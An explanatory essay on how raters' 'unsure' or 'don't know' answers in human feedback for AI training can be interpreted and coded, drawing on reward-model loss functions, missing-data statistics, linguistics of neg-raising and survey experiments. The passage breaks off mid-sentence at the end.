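# Separating "I don't know" from "probably not" in human feedback for AI training

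## What a rater can mean by not answering

Human feedback in AI training consists of people's judgements about a system's outputs, which developers use to change how the system behaves. For example, a rater might be asked whether a chatbot's reply to a question about blood-pressure tablets contains a false claim. The reply says that ibuprofen is safe to take with them. The rater is not a doctor, and given the choice of "yes", "no" and "unsure", she presses "unsure".

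A rater who doesn't answer whether a reply about drug interactions has a problem may know nothing about the subject. Or she may have looked it up and found two sources that disagree, or think the reply is probably fine but dislike saying a flat "no". The developer would want to treat these cases differently, but the stored record is the same in all of them.

### From judgements to a trained model

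*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them by giving each answer to a question a single numerical score. Finally, they have the language model write new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In current systems, this is one of several stages of training. Developers also train on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics, and use human preferences mostly for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule.

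People never read most of the answers that the reward model scores, so a mistake in how developers record human judgements can spread well beyond the answers that people rated.

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links those choices to scores. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

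$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A's share is $e$ raised to the power of A's score, divided by the sum of $e$ raised to the power of each score. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give A 50%, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

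$$L = -\left[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the label: 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if she chose B. For a clear choice, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually did. If the model put 73% on A and she chose A, the loss is 0.31; if she chose B, it is 1.31. Training shifts the scores until the average loss over all comparisons is as small as the developers can make it.

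The blood-pressure task has only one reply to judge, but the loss has the same form. Let $p$ be the model's probability that the reply contains a false claim, and $y$ the rater's verdict, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then $L = -[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$.

Neither formula has a value reserved for "unsure", so somebody has to pick a coding rule, which turns each response into a training target of 0, 0.5 or 1, or drops the item. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) asked people to compare short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and let them answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. It coded "equally good" as $\mu = 0.5$ and left the "cannot compare" pairs out of the data. The convention has lasted, though not always in full. *RENEW* (2026) uses the preference labels 0, 1 and 0.5, with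 0.5 for "equally preferred", and has no label for a pair that the rater could not compare.

### Seven states behind one button

The simplest reason to press "unsure" is that the rater doesn't know enough to judge the claim about ibuprofen, so she has no estimate worth recording. A careful trainer would keep her response out of the training target and send the item to a pharmacist. If the trainer insisted on a verdict, she would have to go by something other than the facts, such as tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "non-attitude" from opinion research for an answer that somebody gives without holding any opinion. They propose excluding such answers or giving them less weight, since no method can extract a preference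 the rater doesn't have.

A rater's lack of knowledge is easy to mistake for ambiguity in the item. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) measures an item's ambiguity from disagreement among raters and their "can't solve" responses. That is reasonable if the raters are competent. But if lay raters judged medical claims, the measure would mark a claim as ambiguous when they didn't know the answer, even if a pharmacist could settle it in a minute.

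Suppose the rater is a nurse who has read two guidelines, one reassuring about ibuprofen and one not. She also presses "unsure", but because her evidence is evenly balanced, she does have an estimate, somewhere near 50%. A trainer would want to record it as a target of 0.5, since a model that learns to assign about 50% to a contested claim has learned something correct. Jane Friedman draws a similar distinction in *Suspended Judgment*, arguing that a person who suspends judgement has an attitude of indecision towards the question, which is more than merely lacking a belief about it. One more leaflet should barely change the nurse's estimate, whereas the lay rater might adopt the view of whatever she read first.

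A third rater doesn't answer because she thinks an error is unlikely, perhaps 10%, but finds "no" too strong. Her judgement belongs in the training data as a low number, so the trainer should offer a "probably not" button or a percentage scale. Recording it as "I don't know" would discard evidence. Recording ignorance as "probably no false claim" seems worse, at least for medical users, because it adds a reassurance that no rater gave.

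Comparisons add two further states, ties and incomparability. In a tie, the rater judges both answers about equally good, perhaps because they give the same correct advice in different words. A target of 0.5 suits ties because it pulls the two scores together. Answers are incomparable when the rater cannot rank them but does not find them equal, as when one is accurate but curt and the other is kind and clear but omits a warning. Fixing a clumsy phrase in one answer can help distinguish the two states. If the answers were tied, the rater should now prefer the improved one, so a rater who still cannot choose did not consider them equal.

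The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent incomparable answers because it gives each answer a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A trainer would do better to leave such a pair out of the overall comparison and ask about accuracy, completeness and tone separately, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for responses with mixed strengths and weaknesses.

Sometimes the question is at fault, as when a rater is asked whether the children's dose in a reply is dangerous and the reply gives no children's dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) discusses the classic example, "The king of France is not bald", said when France has no king. For the philosopher P. F. Strawson, the question of truth or falsity does not arise. Bertrand Russell held that the sentence is true on one reading, because there is no such king. Two raters could likewise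 agree on every fact about the reply, yet one could answer "no" and the other "unsure". More raters or better-qualified ones would not help, so the trainer has to rewrite the question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) makes the corresponding distinction for language models, between a model that is unable to answer and a question that is objectively unanswerable.

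Finally, the rater may be able to judge the reply but unwilling to. The reply might describe an overdose in detail, or she might fear a penalty for a wrong verdict. Skipping doesn't show what she thought of the reply, but the trainer should still find out why she skipped. If raters skip the most disturbing replies, the model learns from a set that is milder than the full one. Statisticians call such answers "missing not at random" because the reasons they are missing are connected with what they would have been.

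Ghafouri and colleagues advise trainers to offer an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, to track how often raters use it, and not to penalise them for it. They add that heavy use may indicate ambiguous items or unclear criteria. It may equally indicate that too few raters have the relevant expertise, such as pharmacists. If there is only one button, trainers can't tell from the number of clicks which of these problems to fix.

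Most of the states above still need to be sorted even if the reward model allows for noise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it simply, by assuming a 10% chance that the person responds at random, however large the difference between the clips. More elaborate models estimate separate errors for each rater or item. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such tools exist, but reply that a single noise distribution blurs the difference between a response with no information in it and one that is informative only under a particular wording. There is also a simpler reason to sort the states. A noise model helps to recover a verdict from unreliable reports of it, but there is no verdict to recover when the question is ill-posed or the pair is incomparable.

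### "I don't think so"

More buttons help only if raters and trainers understand the words on them the same way, and ordinary English makes that harder.

Suppose a colleague asks a rater whether a reply contains a false claim, and she says "I don't think so". Literally, this means only that she lacks the belief that it does. Most listeners take her to mean that she believes it doesn't, which is a stronger claim. If $B$ stands for "the rater believes that" and $p$ for "the reply contains a false claim", the literal meaning is $\neg B(p)$ and the stronger one is $B(\neg p)$. Linguists call the stronger reading neg-raising, because the "not" seems to have moved up from the inner clause to the main verb.

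The two differ whenever the speaker has no view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may have no view because she hasn't made up her mind or because she hasn't thought about the matter. The nurse with her two guidelines hasn't made up her mind, while the lay rater may well not have thought about the question at all.

Why do listeners jump to the stronger reading? Horn, in *The Cloud of Unknowing*, sets out an explanation by the linguist Renate Bartsch, which runs as follows:

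1. The listener assumes that the speaker has come to some conclusion, so she believes either $p$ or $\neg p$.
2. The speaker says that she does not believe $p$.
3. The listener infers that she believes $\neg p$.

The logic is valid, and its first step, assuming that the person has an opinion, is usually harmless in everyday talk. But that assumption is false for a rater who presses "unsure" because she doesn't know. A trainer who reads her "I don't think so" as "probably not" is wrongly assuming she has an opinion.

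Only some expressions allow this stronger reading. Horn lists "be likely" among those that do, and "know", "be certain" and "be sure" among those that do not. So "it isn't likely that there is an error" is literally compatible with a 50% chance of one, but readers will tend to take it as "an error is unlikely". "I'm not certain that there is an error" does not suggest that an error is unlikely. With "know", the next word also matters. "I don't know whether this is right" expresses no view either way. "I don't know that this is right" is often a polite way to question the grounds for a claim, and Horn notes that it is compatible with knowing the claim to be false, so "whether" is safer on a button.

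A trainer also cannot assume that a translated label keeps its meaning, because German *hoffen* allows neg-raising and English "hope" usually does not. Linguists still dispute whether grammar or inference produces neg-raising, but the label is ambiguous either way.

### Finding nothing and finding a contradiction

The same gap appears in another form when raters check facts. Suppose the lay rater searches for support for the claim about ibuprofen instead of guessing, and finds none. She could report "no evidence found", which a trainer could easily store as "false".

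In an essay reprinted in BMJ's *Beware evidence-based evangelists* (2013), the physician R. S. Braithwaite criticized a similar ambiguity in medicine, in the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest". Braithwaite observes that it is technically correct to say there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street saves lives, because nobody has run the trial. In practice the phrase can mean that research has shown a treatment to have no benefit, that the research is inconclusive, or that the decision is close and the right choice varies by patient.

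How much an empty search should count depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Say that the rater starts at 50% on the claim that ibuprofen is safe with these tablets. If the claim is true, her search turns up support with probability $s$; if it is false, it turns up none. After an empty search, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the claim is true at

$$\frac{0.5(1-s)}{0.5(1-s) + 0.5} = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

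For a pharmacist with a good interactions database, $s$ might be 0.9, and the probability falls to about 9%. For a lay rater with ten minutes and poor search terms, $s$ might be 0.1, and the probability falls only to 47%. Both would write "no evidence found", but only the pharmacist's failed search is much evidence against the claim.

Braithwaite proposes four replacements for the phrase that fit the rater's task well. "Inconclusive, and we don't know what is best" expresses ignorance. "Inconclusive, but my experience suggests X" contains an estimate, which the trainer should record as one. "Proven to have no benefit" is evidence against the claim. If the answer is a close call that depends on the patient, the trainer should split the claim, since ibuprofen may be safe for one group of patients and not for another. A fact-checking form can distinguish these answers if it has separate entries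 for a supporting source, a contradicting source, and no relevant source, along with a note of where the rater looked.

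## What is lost when a non-answer is turned into a number

Suppose a developer asks 100 raters whether a chatbot's reply breaks a rule against dangerous medical advice. Twenty say yes, 30 say no and 50 say "don't know". The developer wants a single number for the share of raters who think the reply breaks the rule, and that number depends on how she handles the 50 "don't know" responses.

| Rule for "don't know" | Calculation | Result | Share of the 50 treated as "yes" |
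|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as "no" | 20/100 | 20% | 0% |
| Drop it | 20/50 | 40% | 40%, the same as among raters who answered |
| Count it as half a "yes" | (20 + 25)/100 | 45% | 50% |

How the developer counts "don't know" affects what a model learns from these labels. The cross-entropy loss for a single reply is smallest when the model's probability equals the average target, so a classifier would learn 20%, 40% or 45% from the same 100 clicks. If the developer removes every reply that scores above one third, she keeps this one only if she counts "don't know" as "no".

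### What the answers alone allow

The economist Charles Manski starts from what the data show before anybody assumes anything about the missing answers. Let $q$ be the share of the 50 silent raters who would say yes if they gave a verdict. Then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \underbrace{0.4 \times 0.5}_{\text{answered}} + \underbrace{q \times 0.5}_{\text{did not answer}}$$

We know every term in this equation from the survey except $q$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true share is between 20% and 70%. Each rule in the table amounts to a guess at $q$.

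Manski (2003) gives the general bounds in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. The lower bound is the share of all raters who said yes, and the upper bound adds everyone who didn't answer. The range is therefore as wide as the share of non-answers, here 50 percentage points. Asking 10,000 raters would not narrow it if half of them still said "don't know". Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) show in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* that on a scale from 1 to $M$, the average is uncertain by $M-1$ times the missing share. With half the answers missing on a five-star scale, the average could be off by two stars.

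Even a range that wide is useful, because its width shows the developer whether her coding rule matters. With 20 yes, 75 no and 5 "don't know", the range is 20% to 25%, and she can pick any rule. With 50 "don't know", she can't tell whether a majority would find a violation.

She can narrow the range to 20% to 40% by assuming that the silent raters would say yes no more often than the others, which makes $q$ at most 0.4. Dropping the non-answers requires the stronger assumption that $q$ is exactly 0.4. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Horowitz and Manski (1995) had already made the point about surveys, where an exact figure usually requires untestable assumptions but bounds do not.

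The bounds assume that each of the 50 has a verdict she didn't give. That is true of a rater who thinks "probably not" or who fears a penalty for a wrong answer, but not of one who has no view. For her, $q$ could only describe what she would guess under pressure.

### When raters skip the hard items

Developers usually have thousands of replies with only a few raters for each, so they also need to consider which replies go unlabeled. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases, which Carpenter and Smuk describe in *Missing data*.

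In this example, a developer has 1,000 replies, half of them easy to judge and half hard. The rule is broken in 10% of the easy replies and 50% of the hard ones, so the true rate of violations is 30%. In each case below, the developer ends up with 600 labels.

- **Missing completely at random.** The chance that a label is missing has nothing to do with the reply or the verdict. For example, a server fault wipes 40% of the labels.
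- **Missing at random.** The chance depends on something the developer has recorded, and on nothing else that matters. Here raters answer 90% of the easy replies and 30% of the hard ones, but among hard replies they skip violations and harmless replies equally often.
- **Missing not at random.** The chance depends on the missing verdict itself, even among replies of the same difficulty. Here raters answer only 20% of the hard replies that break the rule, perhaps because a violation takes more knowledge to confirm, and 40% of the hard replies that don't.

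| Case | Easy: violations / labels | Hard: violations / labels | Rate after dropping skips | Rate after reweighting by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 30 / 300 | 150 / 300 | 30% | 30% |
| At random | 45 / 450 | 75 / 150 | 20% | 30% |
| Not at random | 45 / 450 | 50 / 150 | 16% | 22% |

If a server fault caused the skips, dropping the skipped replies reduces precision but doesn't bias the average. If raters skip by difficulty, dropping them does bias the average, but the developer can correct this by calculating the rate separately for easy and hard replies and weighting each group by its share of all replies. If skipping depends on the verdict, reweighting helps a little but still leaves the estimate far too low. Skipping by difficulty can count as "missing at random", a confusing name for a pattern that isn't random in the everyday sense. Seaman, Galati and colleagues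 (2013) complain in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that researchers have used the term inconsistently.

Skipped ratings are less likely to bias a classifier than an average. Carpenter and Smuk show that a regression on the complete records is valid if, given the model's inputs, the chance of a complete record doesn't depend on the outcome. So if skipping depends only on difficulty, and the classifier can tell hard replies from easy ones, it still learns the correct 10% and 50%, though it learns the 50% from 150 examples instead of 500. The result also requires a model of the right form, and a classifier trained mostly on easy cases may not meet that condition.

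Logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a violation, is a bit more robust to missing labels. Suppose raters labeled violations half as often as harmless replies, at every level of difficulty. That would halve the odds everywhere, and only the model's constant term would be wrong. The classifier would still rank replies correctly, but it would underestimate each reply's probability of being a violation. That may be good enough for choosing the better of two replies, but not for applying a fixed threshold. In the table's last row, though, only the odds for hard replies are halved. The true odds of a violation are nine times as high for hard replies as for easy ones, but the classifier would learn that they are only 4.5 times as high.

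The developer can only partly tell from her data which case she is in. If raters skip hard replies more often than easy ones, she can rule out the server fault. But she would also see 50 violations among 150 labelled hard replies if a third of all hard replies broke the rule and raters skipped violating and compliant ones equally often. Carpenter and Smuk stress that she can never determine from the data whether they did. Intuition about the direction of the bias is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people with very low and very high earnings were the least likely to report them, while customers with extreme opinions were the most likely to post reviews.

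The developer could settle this by having pharmacists label a random sample of the 350 skipped hard replies. The pharmacists would find violations in about 57% of them, compared with 33% of the labelled ones.

Chen and colleagues propose a cheaper source of information, a language model that reads every item, including those without a human rating. Say that, among hard replies, the model flags 80% of those labelled as violations, 10% of those labelled harmless, and 50% of those raters skipped. If it flags violations and harmless replies at the same rates among the skipped replies, the share $q$ of violations among them satisfies $0.8q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.5$, which again gives 57%. With finer rating scales, the method may yield only a range. In experiments with real customer-service dialogues and partly simulated data, the ranges were about 89% narrower than without the model.

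The method requires that, among items with the same true rating, the model's output is unrelated to whether the person answered. That roughly held for customer service, where the model's measurements added little or nothing to predictions of who would leave a rating. It is more doubtful when raters skip replies they find difficult, because the language model may miss more of the violations among those same replies.

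### Half a vote or no vote

When raters compare two answers, the coding rule also determines which way training moves the scores. If $d = r_A - r_B$ is the gap between the answers' scores and $\sigma(d)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers A, the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\mu \log \sigma(d) - (1-\mu)\log(1-\sigma(d))$.

The derivative of $\log\sigma(d)$ is $1-\sigma(d)$, and the derivative of $\log(1-\sigma(d))$ is $-\sigma(d)$. So

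$$\frac{dL}{dd} = -\mu(1-\sigma(d)) + (1-\mu)\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - \mu$$

Training moves the gap opposite to this slope. Suppose the reward model currently scores A two points higher, so $\sigma(d)$ is 0.88.

| Rater's response | Target | Slope | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 1 | −0.12 | Widens it slightly |
| Prefers B | 0 | +0.88 | Narrows it strongly |
| Any response coded as half | 0.5 | +0.38 | Narrows it |
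| Any response that the trainer drops | none | 0 | None |

A target of 0.5 pulls the two scores together, and pulls harder the further apart they are, which is correct for a tie. It is often thought of as neutral, but it is neutral only when the scores are already equal.

A label of 0.5 is wrong for a rater who can't tell, because she has no evidence that the two answers are close in quality. Suppose answer A gives the right advice about a drug interaction and answer B gives dangerous advice. Pharmacists prefer A 95% of the time, and their labels alone would teach the reward model a gap of 2.9 points. If half of the labels instead come from lay raters who press "can't tell", and the trainer codes those as 0.5, the average target falls to 0.725 and the gap shrinks to about one point. If the trainer drops them, the gap stays at 2.9.

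Dropping a tie causes the opposite problem. If two answers give the same advice in different words, and the model has learned from other pairs to favour longer answers, dropping the tie leaves nothing to correct its preference for the longer one. So ties should stay in the training data, either with a target of 0.5 or in a probability model with a separate outcome for ties, while "can't tell" should stay out of the loss. The same reasoning applies to single items, where the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score is $p - y$. Researchers have compared several ways of coding "uncertain" labels for chest X-rays.

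People who decline to choose often still lean one way. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Sixty people had to choose, and 62 others could also answer "flip a coin". The forced group gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient. The other group cast 581 votes for the more popular patient, 74 for the less popular one and 275 for the coin. Dropping the coin votes would put the popular patient's share at 89%, and splitting them evenly would put it at 77%. The researchers rejected both rules as ways to recover the forced result. To match that result, about 71% of the coin votes would have to go to the popular patient, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike.

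Forced answers can misrepresent people's preferences. When the only difference between the patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who were allowed to flip a coin chose to flip it. A trainer who saw only the forced choices would infer a strong preference from a difference that most people didn't want to act on.

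### When abstentions show where the line is

A non-answer left out of the loss is still worth keeping, because the pattern of non-answers can be informative. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies a learner that chooses which items to send to a labeller, who may give a wrong label or abstain.

Suppose that replies differ only in the dose they recommend, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that they break the rule above some unknown dose. A rater finds very low and very high doses easy to judge and abstains more often as the dose nears the line. The learner can then find the line as follows:

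1. It asks repeatedly about doses a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the range.
2. If the rater answers significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint, the line must be closer to the midpoint. The learner discards the lowest quarter of the range.
3. If she answers significantly more often at the three-quarter point than at the midpoint, it discards the highest quarter. A clear majority of "safe" or "dangerous" labels at either outer point can also justify a cut.
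4. It repeats the procedure on what remains until the range is narrow enough.

The method is reliable as long as the abstention rate never falls on the way towards the line, and it needs far fewer questions if the rate rises steeply. Suppose the rater abstains with probability $1-\Delta^{\alpha}$ at distance $\Delta$ from the line, and her labels approach coin flips near the line at a rate set by $\beta$. To locate the line to within $\epsilon$, a learner that relies on the labels needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-\alpha-2\beta}$ questions. One that uses the abstentions needs only about $\epsilon^{-\alpha}$, however noisy the labels are. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and a precision of 0.01, that is a million questions against a hundred, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors.

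The learner needs the steep rise. If the rater abstains 68% of the time at every dose between 0.2 and 0.4, the learner can't tell from her abstentions where in that range the line falls, and has to go back to her labels.

Yan and colleagues remark that an abstention, unlike a noisy label, never misleads the learner. That follows from their assumption that people abstain more often on cases near the line between two labels, but other assumptions are just as natural. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) covers labellers whose abstention rates are unknown, including some with a "knowledge blind spot". A rater who knows nothing about children's doses will abstain on all of them, including doses that any paediatrician would call dangerous. A learner that treated her abstentions as a sign that those doses were near the line between safe and dangerous would look for the line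 in the wrong place.

### A label for "incomparable"

A single line between safe and dangerous also can't describe a pair of answers when each is better on a different objective. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) gives the rater four labels: A is better, B is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The model scores each answer on each of $K$ objectives, such as accuracy and tone, and turns the $K$ score differences into probabilities for the four labels.

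They require the most probable label to be:

- "A is better" when A is far ahead on every objective, and "B is better" when B is;
- "equal" when the two are level on every objective;
- "incomparable" when A is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the others.

Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet these requirements, undemanding as they sound, and also have a convex loss for every label. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so any low point that training finds is the lowest there is. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the score gap $d$ because its slope, $\sigma(d)-\mu$, always increases with $d$.

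The proof uses pairs in which A leads by $x$ on accuracy and trails by $x$ on tone, with $x$ ranging from very negative to very positive. It relies on the fact that a convex function that levels off at both ends must be flat throughout. The loss for a label is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it levels off wherever that probability settles at a value above zero.

1. "Incomparable" must be the most probable of the four labels at both ends, so its probability there is above one quarter. Its loss levels off at both ends, and its probability is therefore the same constant $c$ everywhere on the line.
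2. At $x = 0$ "equal" must be more probable than $c$, which means $c$ is below one half. At the ends "equal" must be less probable than $c$. A convex loss allows such a drop only if the probability of "equal" goes all the way to zero.
3. At each end, "A is better" and "B is better" then share the remaining $1-c$. Neither may exceed $c$, so both stay above zero. By the same argument as for "incomparable", both are constant along the line.
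4. If three of the four probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equal" is zero at the ends, so it is zero at $x=0$ as well, which contradicts step 2.

Without convexity, training may end at a solution that is not the best one. This is a smaller problem for large reward models, because a neural network's loss is already non-convex in its weights. The theorem matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee about what the model has learned.

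The alternative that Drago and colleagues propose accepts the non-convexity and extends the Bradley-Terry model. With $\delta_k$ for A's lead on objective $k$, the four labels get the scores

$$h_A = \tfrac12\sum_k \delta_k, \quad h_B = -\tfrac12\sum_k \delta_k, \quad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \quad h_{\text{inc}} = \gamma\sqrt{K}\,\mathrm{sd}(\delta) + \beta$$

A label's probability is $e$ raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four labels. The standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}(\delta)$ is large when A's leads differ a lot between objectives, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rater reacts to such conflict. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the exponents above) set how readily she calls answers equal or incomparable. With two objectives, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the model gives these probabilities:

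| A's lead on accuracy, tone | A better | B better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3, −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

An ordinary reward model that codes every non-preference as 0.5 would treat the last two rows the same. Here they are distinct, even though A's leads sum to zero in both.

If training stops at a solution that is not the best, the model's guaranteed accuracy includes an error term that grows with the share of "incomparable" labels and doesn't shrink with more data. One procedure finds the best solution for two objectives, but finding it for three is an open problem. The labels also don't fully identify the objectives. With two, the trainer can't tell from the comparisons which is accuracy and which is tone, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well. With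 four or more, an answer that is at least as good on every objective and better on some may no longer be more likely to be labeled "better" than "incomparable". The model has been demonstrated only in a small simulated grid world.

Who uses the "incomparable" label also matters. Drago and colleagues distinguish conflict between objectives from incomplete information and ambiguous questions, but model only the conflict. If lay raters chose "incomparable" because they didn't understand either answer, the model would infer a conflict between objectives that may not exist.

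### Why raters abstain

Each of these methods assumes a reason why people don't answer, and the mathematics can't show which assumption is true of a given group of raters. McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out in a second experiment. They gave 132 participants 40 kidney decisions each, with the coin as an option, and set aside the 26 who never used it. For each of the remaining 106, they fitted and compared five possible rules for when a person chooses the coin, along with some general-purpose models.

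No single rule fitted everyone best. "The patients are about equally deserving" fitted best for 29 people and "both patients are deserving" for 22. For 11 people, the best fit was a rule included only for completeness, under which people flip the coin when one patient is much more deserving than the other. A neural network that offers no explanation fitted best for 30. The rule closest to incomparability, under which people flip unless one patient is better on every feature, fitted best for nobody. That is some evidence against relying on conflict as the main explanation, although the rule is only one way to formalise conflict, and 20 decisions per person is little data for fitting a model.

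The kidney questions also gave participants all the facts they were meant to use: each patient's age, drinking and number of dependents. Hardly anyone needed to flip a coin for lack of information. A rater judging a claim about drug interactions, however, may not know enough to answer. To learn how often raters abstain out of ignorance, and how often out of caution or lack of effort, researchers have to run experiments that change the answer options and observe what people do.

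## Survey experiments on offering "don't know"

Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about what people mean by "don't know". Their main tool is the split ballot. They divide a sample at random into two halves and ask both the same question, but only one half sees a "don't know" option. Random assignment should make the halves otherwise alike, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the option.

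Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people about a tax and offer half of them a "don't know" option. In the half without the option, 300 people support the tax and 200 oppose it, so support is 60%. In the other half, 100 people say "don't know". If those 100 have opinions much like everyone else's, they would have split 60 to 40 without the option. That leaves 240 supporters and 160 opponents, so support among those who answer is still 60%. If they have no opinion and would have picked an answer at random, they would have split 50 to 50. That leaves 250 supporters and 150 opponents, so support is 62.5%.

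The balance of opinion can therefore show whether a "don't know" option removes guesses or real opinions, but only in a large sample. Here a fifth of the people were guessing, yet the figures differ by only 2.5 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about six points. An experiment of this size could easily show no effect even when many of the forced answers were guesses.

### Non-attitudes and satisficing

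In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many of the answers pollsters collect are non-attitudes, which people give more or less at random. If Converse was right, a "don't know" option filters guesses out of the data. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested this option in the 1970s and found many "floaters", people who give an opinion unless they are offered "don't know". They admitted they had only a rudimentary understanding of who the floaters were.

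Jon Krosnick proposed a rival explanation in 1991. To answer a question properly, a person has to understand it, recall what she knows, weigh it and fit her view to the options. Many people satisfice instead, settling for an acceptable answer that takes little effort. "Don't know" is about the easiest answer to give, so offering it may lose opinions that people would have reported if pressed.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating Public Opinion from Surveys*, point out that both accounts predict more non-answers when a "don't know" option is available, especially from poorly informed people and on difficult questions. The accounts differ on what happens to the remaining answers.

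| After researchers add "don't know" | If it removes non-attitudes | If it invites satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of opinion among those who answer | Moves away from 50–50 | Stays the same |
| Confidence of those who answer | Rises | No clear prediction |
| Consistency when researchers ask again later | Rises | Stays the same |

### The case for leaving it out

The most influential evidence for satisficing comes from Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They analysed nine experiments in three household surveys conducted face to face and by telephone around 1990.

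People chose "no opinion" more often if they had little education or put little effort into the interview, if the question came late, and if they answered in secret instead of aloud. The finding about education fits either account. The effect of a late question is better evidence for satisficing, because people are more tired at the end of an interview but don't know less. The effect of secrecy is harder to interpret, because people may make less effort when nobody is listening, but they may also find it easier to admit that they have no idea.

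The researchers then tested the quality of the answers in two ways. First, they checked whether people gave the same answer from one interview to the next. If people without opinions guess when they aren't offered "don't know", their answers should change between interviews. For example, if people with real opinions repeat their answer 90% of the time and guessers repeat theirs 50% of the time, overall consistency falls to 82% when a fifth of the sample is guessing. Second, they checked whether answers responded to a deliberate change in the question. For example, fewer people should support a programme if the question gives it a higher price, but the price won't affect a guesser's answer.

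On both tests, the answers were no worse when researchers left out the "no opinion" option. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option may not improve the data and may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions. Many survey organisations took the advice to leave it out. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, doesn't offer "don't know" on attitude questions that people answer by themselves, but lets them skip the question.

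Neither test is perfect. A person with no view on a tax may say "oppose" both times because she dislikes the word "tax", and so look as consistent as somebody who had studied it. Still, the tests put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to add the option, and for two decades few researchers challenged the result.

### The 2024 reassessment

Elkjær and Wlezien ran a much larger split ballot online in late 2022. They asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including the minimum wage, abortion rights and the federal estate tax, and gave a random half a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip any question.

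When the survey offered no "don't know" option, people could still skip questions, but they did so only 10 times out of 19,240. With the option, they gave a non-answer 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. The rate of non-answers ranged from about 6% on the minimum wage to 38.5% on the estate tax, and was about twice as high among people who did badly on a political quiz (22.5%) as among those who did well (10.7%). Letting people skip questions clearly doesn't replace a visible "don't know" button, at least online.

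People who answered despite having a "don't know" option were more confident than people who had no such option. The difference averaged 0.2 standard deviations and was 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence for non-attitudes, on the grounds that satisficing theory doesn't predict it. But the result doesn't seem to clearly distinguish the two explanations. A satisficer, who picks "don't know" to save effort, would probably do so on the questions where her opinion is weakest, which would also raise the average confidence of those who answer.

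The balance of opinion is a better test, and the results on it were mixed. Across all eight policies, offering "don't know" moved opinion away from 50–50 by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.12$). The largest shift on a single question was three points, on COVID vaccine mandates.

The effects were larger among the least informed respondents. They split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who chose a side wanted to keep it. Their answers also moved away from 50–50 by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, while the answers of well-informed people hardly changed. On three of the eight questions, though, the least informed showed no shift in the expected direction.

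Elkjær and Wlezien use these shifts to estimate how many of the "don't knows" were real. They assume that everyone who would say "don't know" either flips a coin when forced to choose or has an opinion, and that those with opinions are split like the people who answer anyway. Let $m$ be support among people who answer when the option is available, $c$ support when it isn't, $d$ the share who would say "don't know", and $r$ the share of those who would flip a coin. Then

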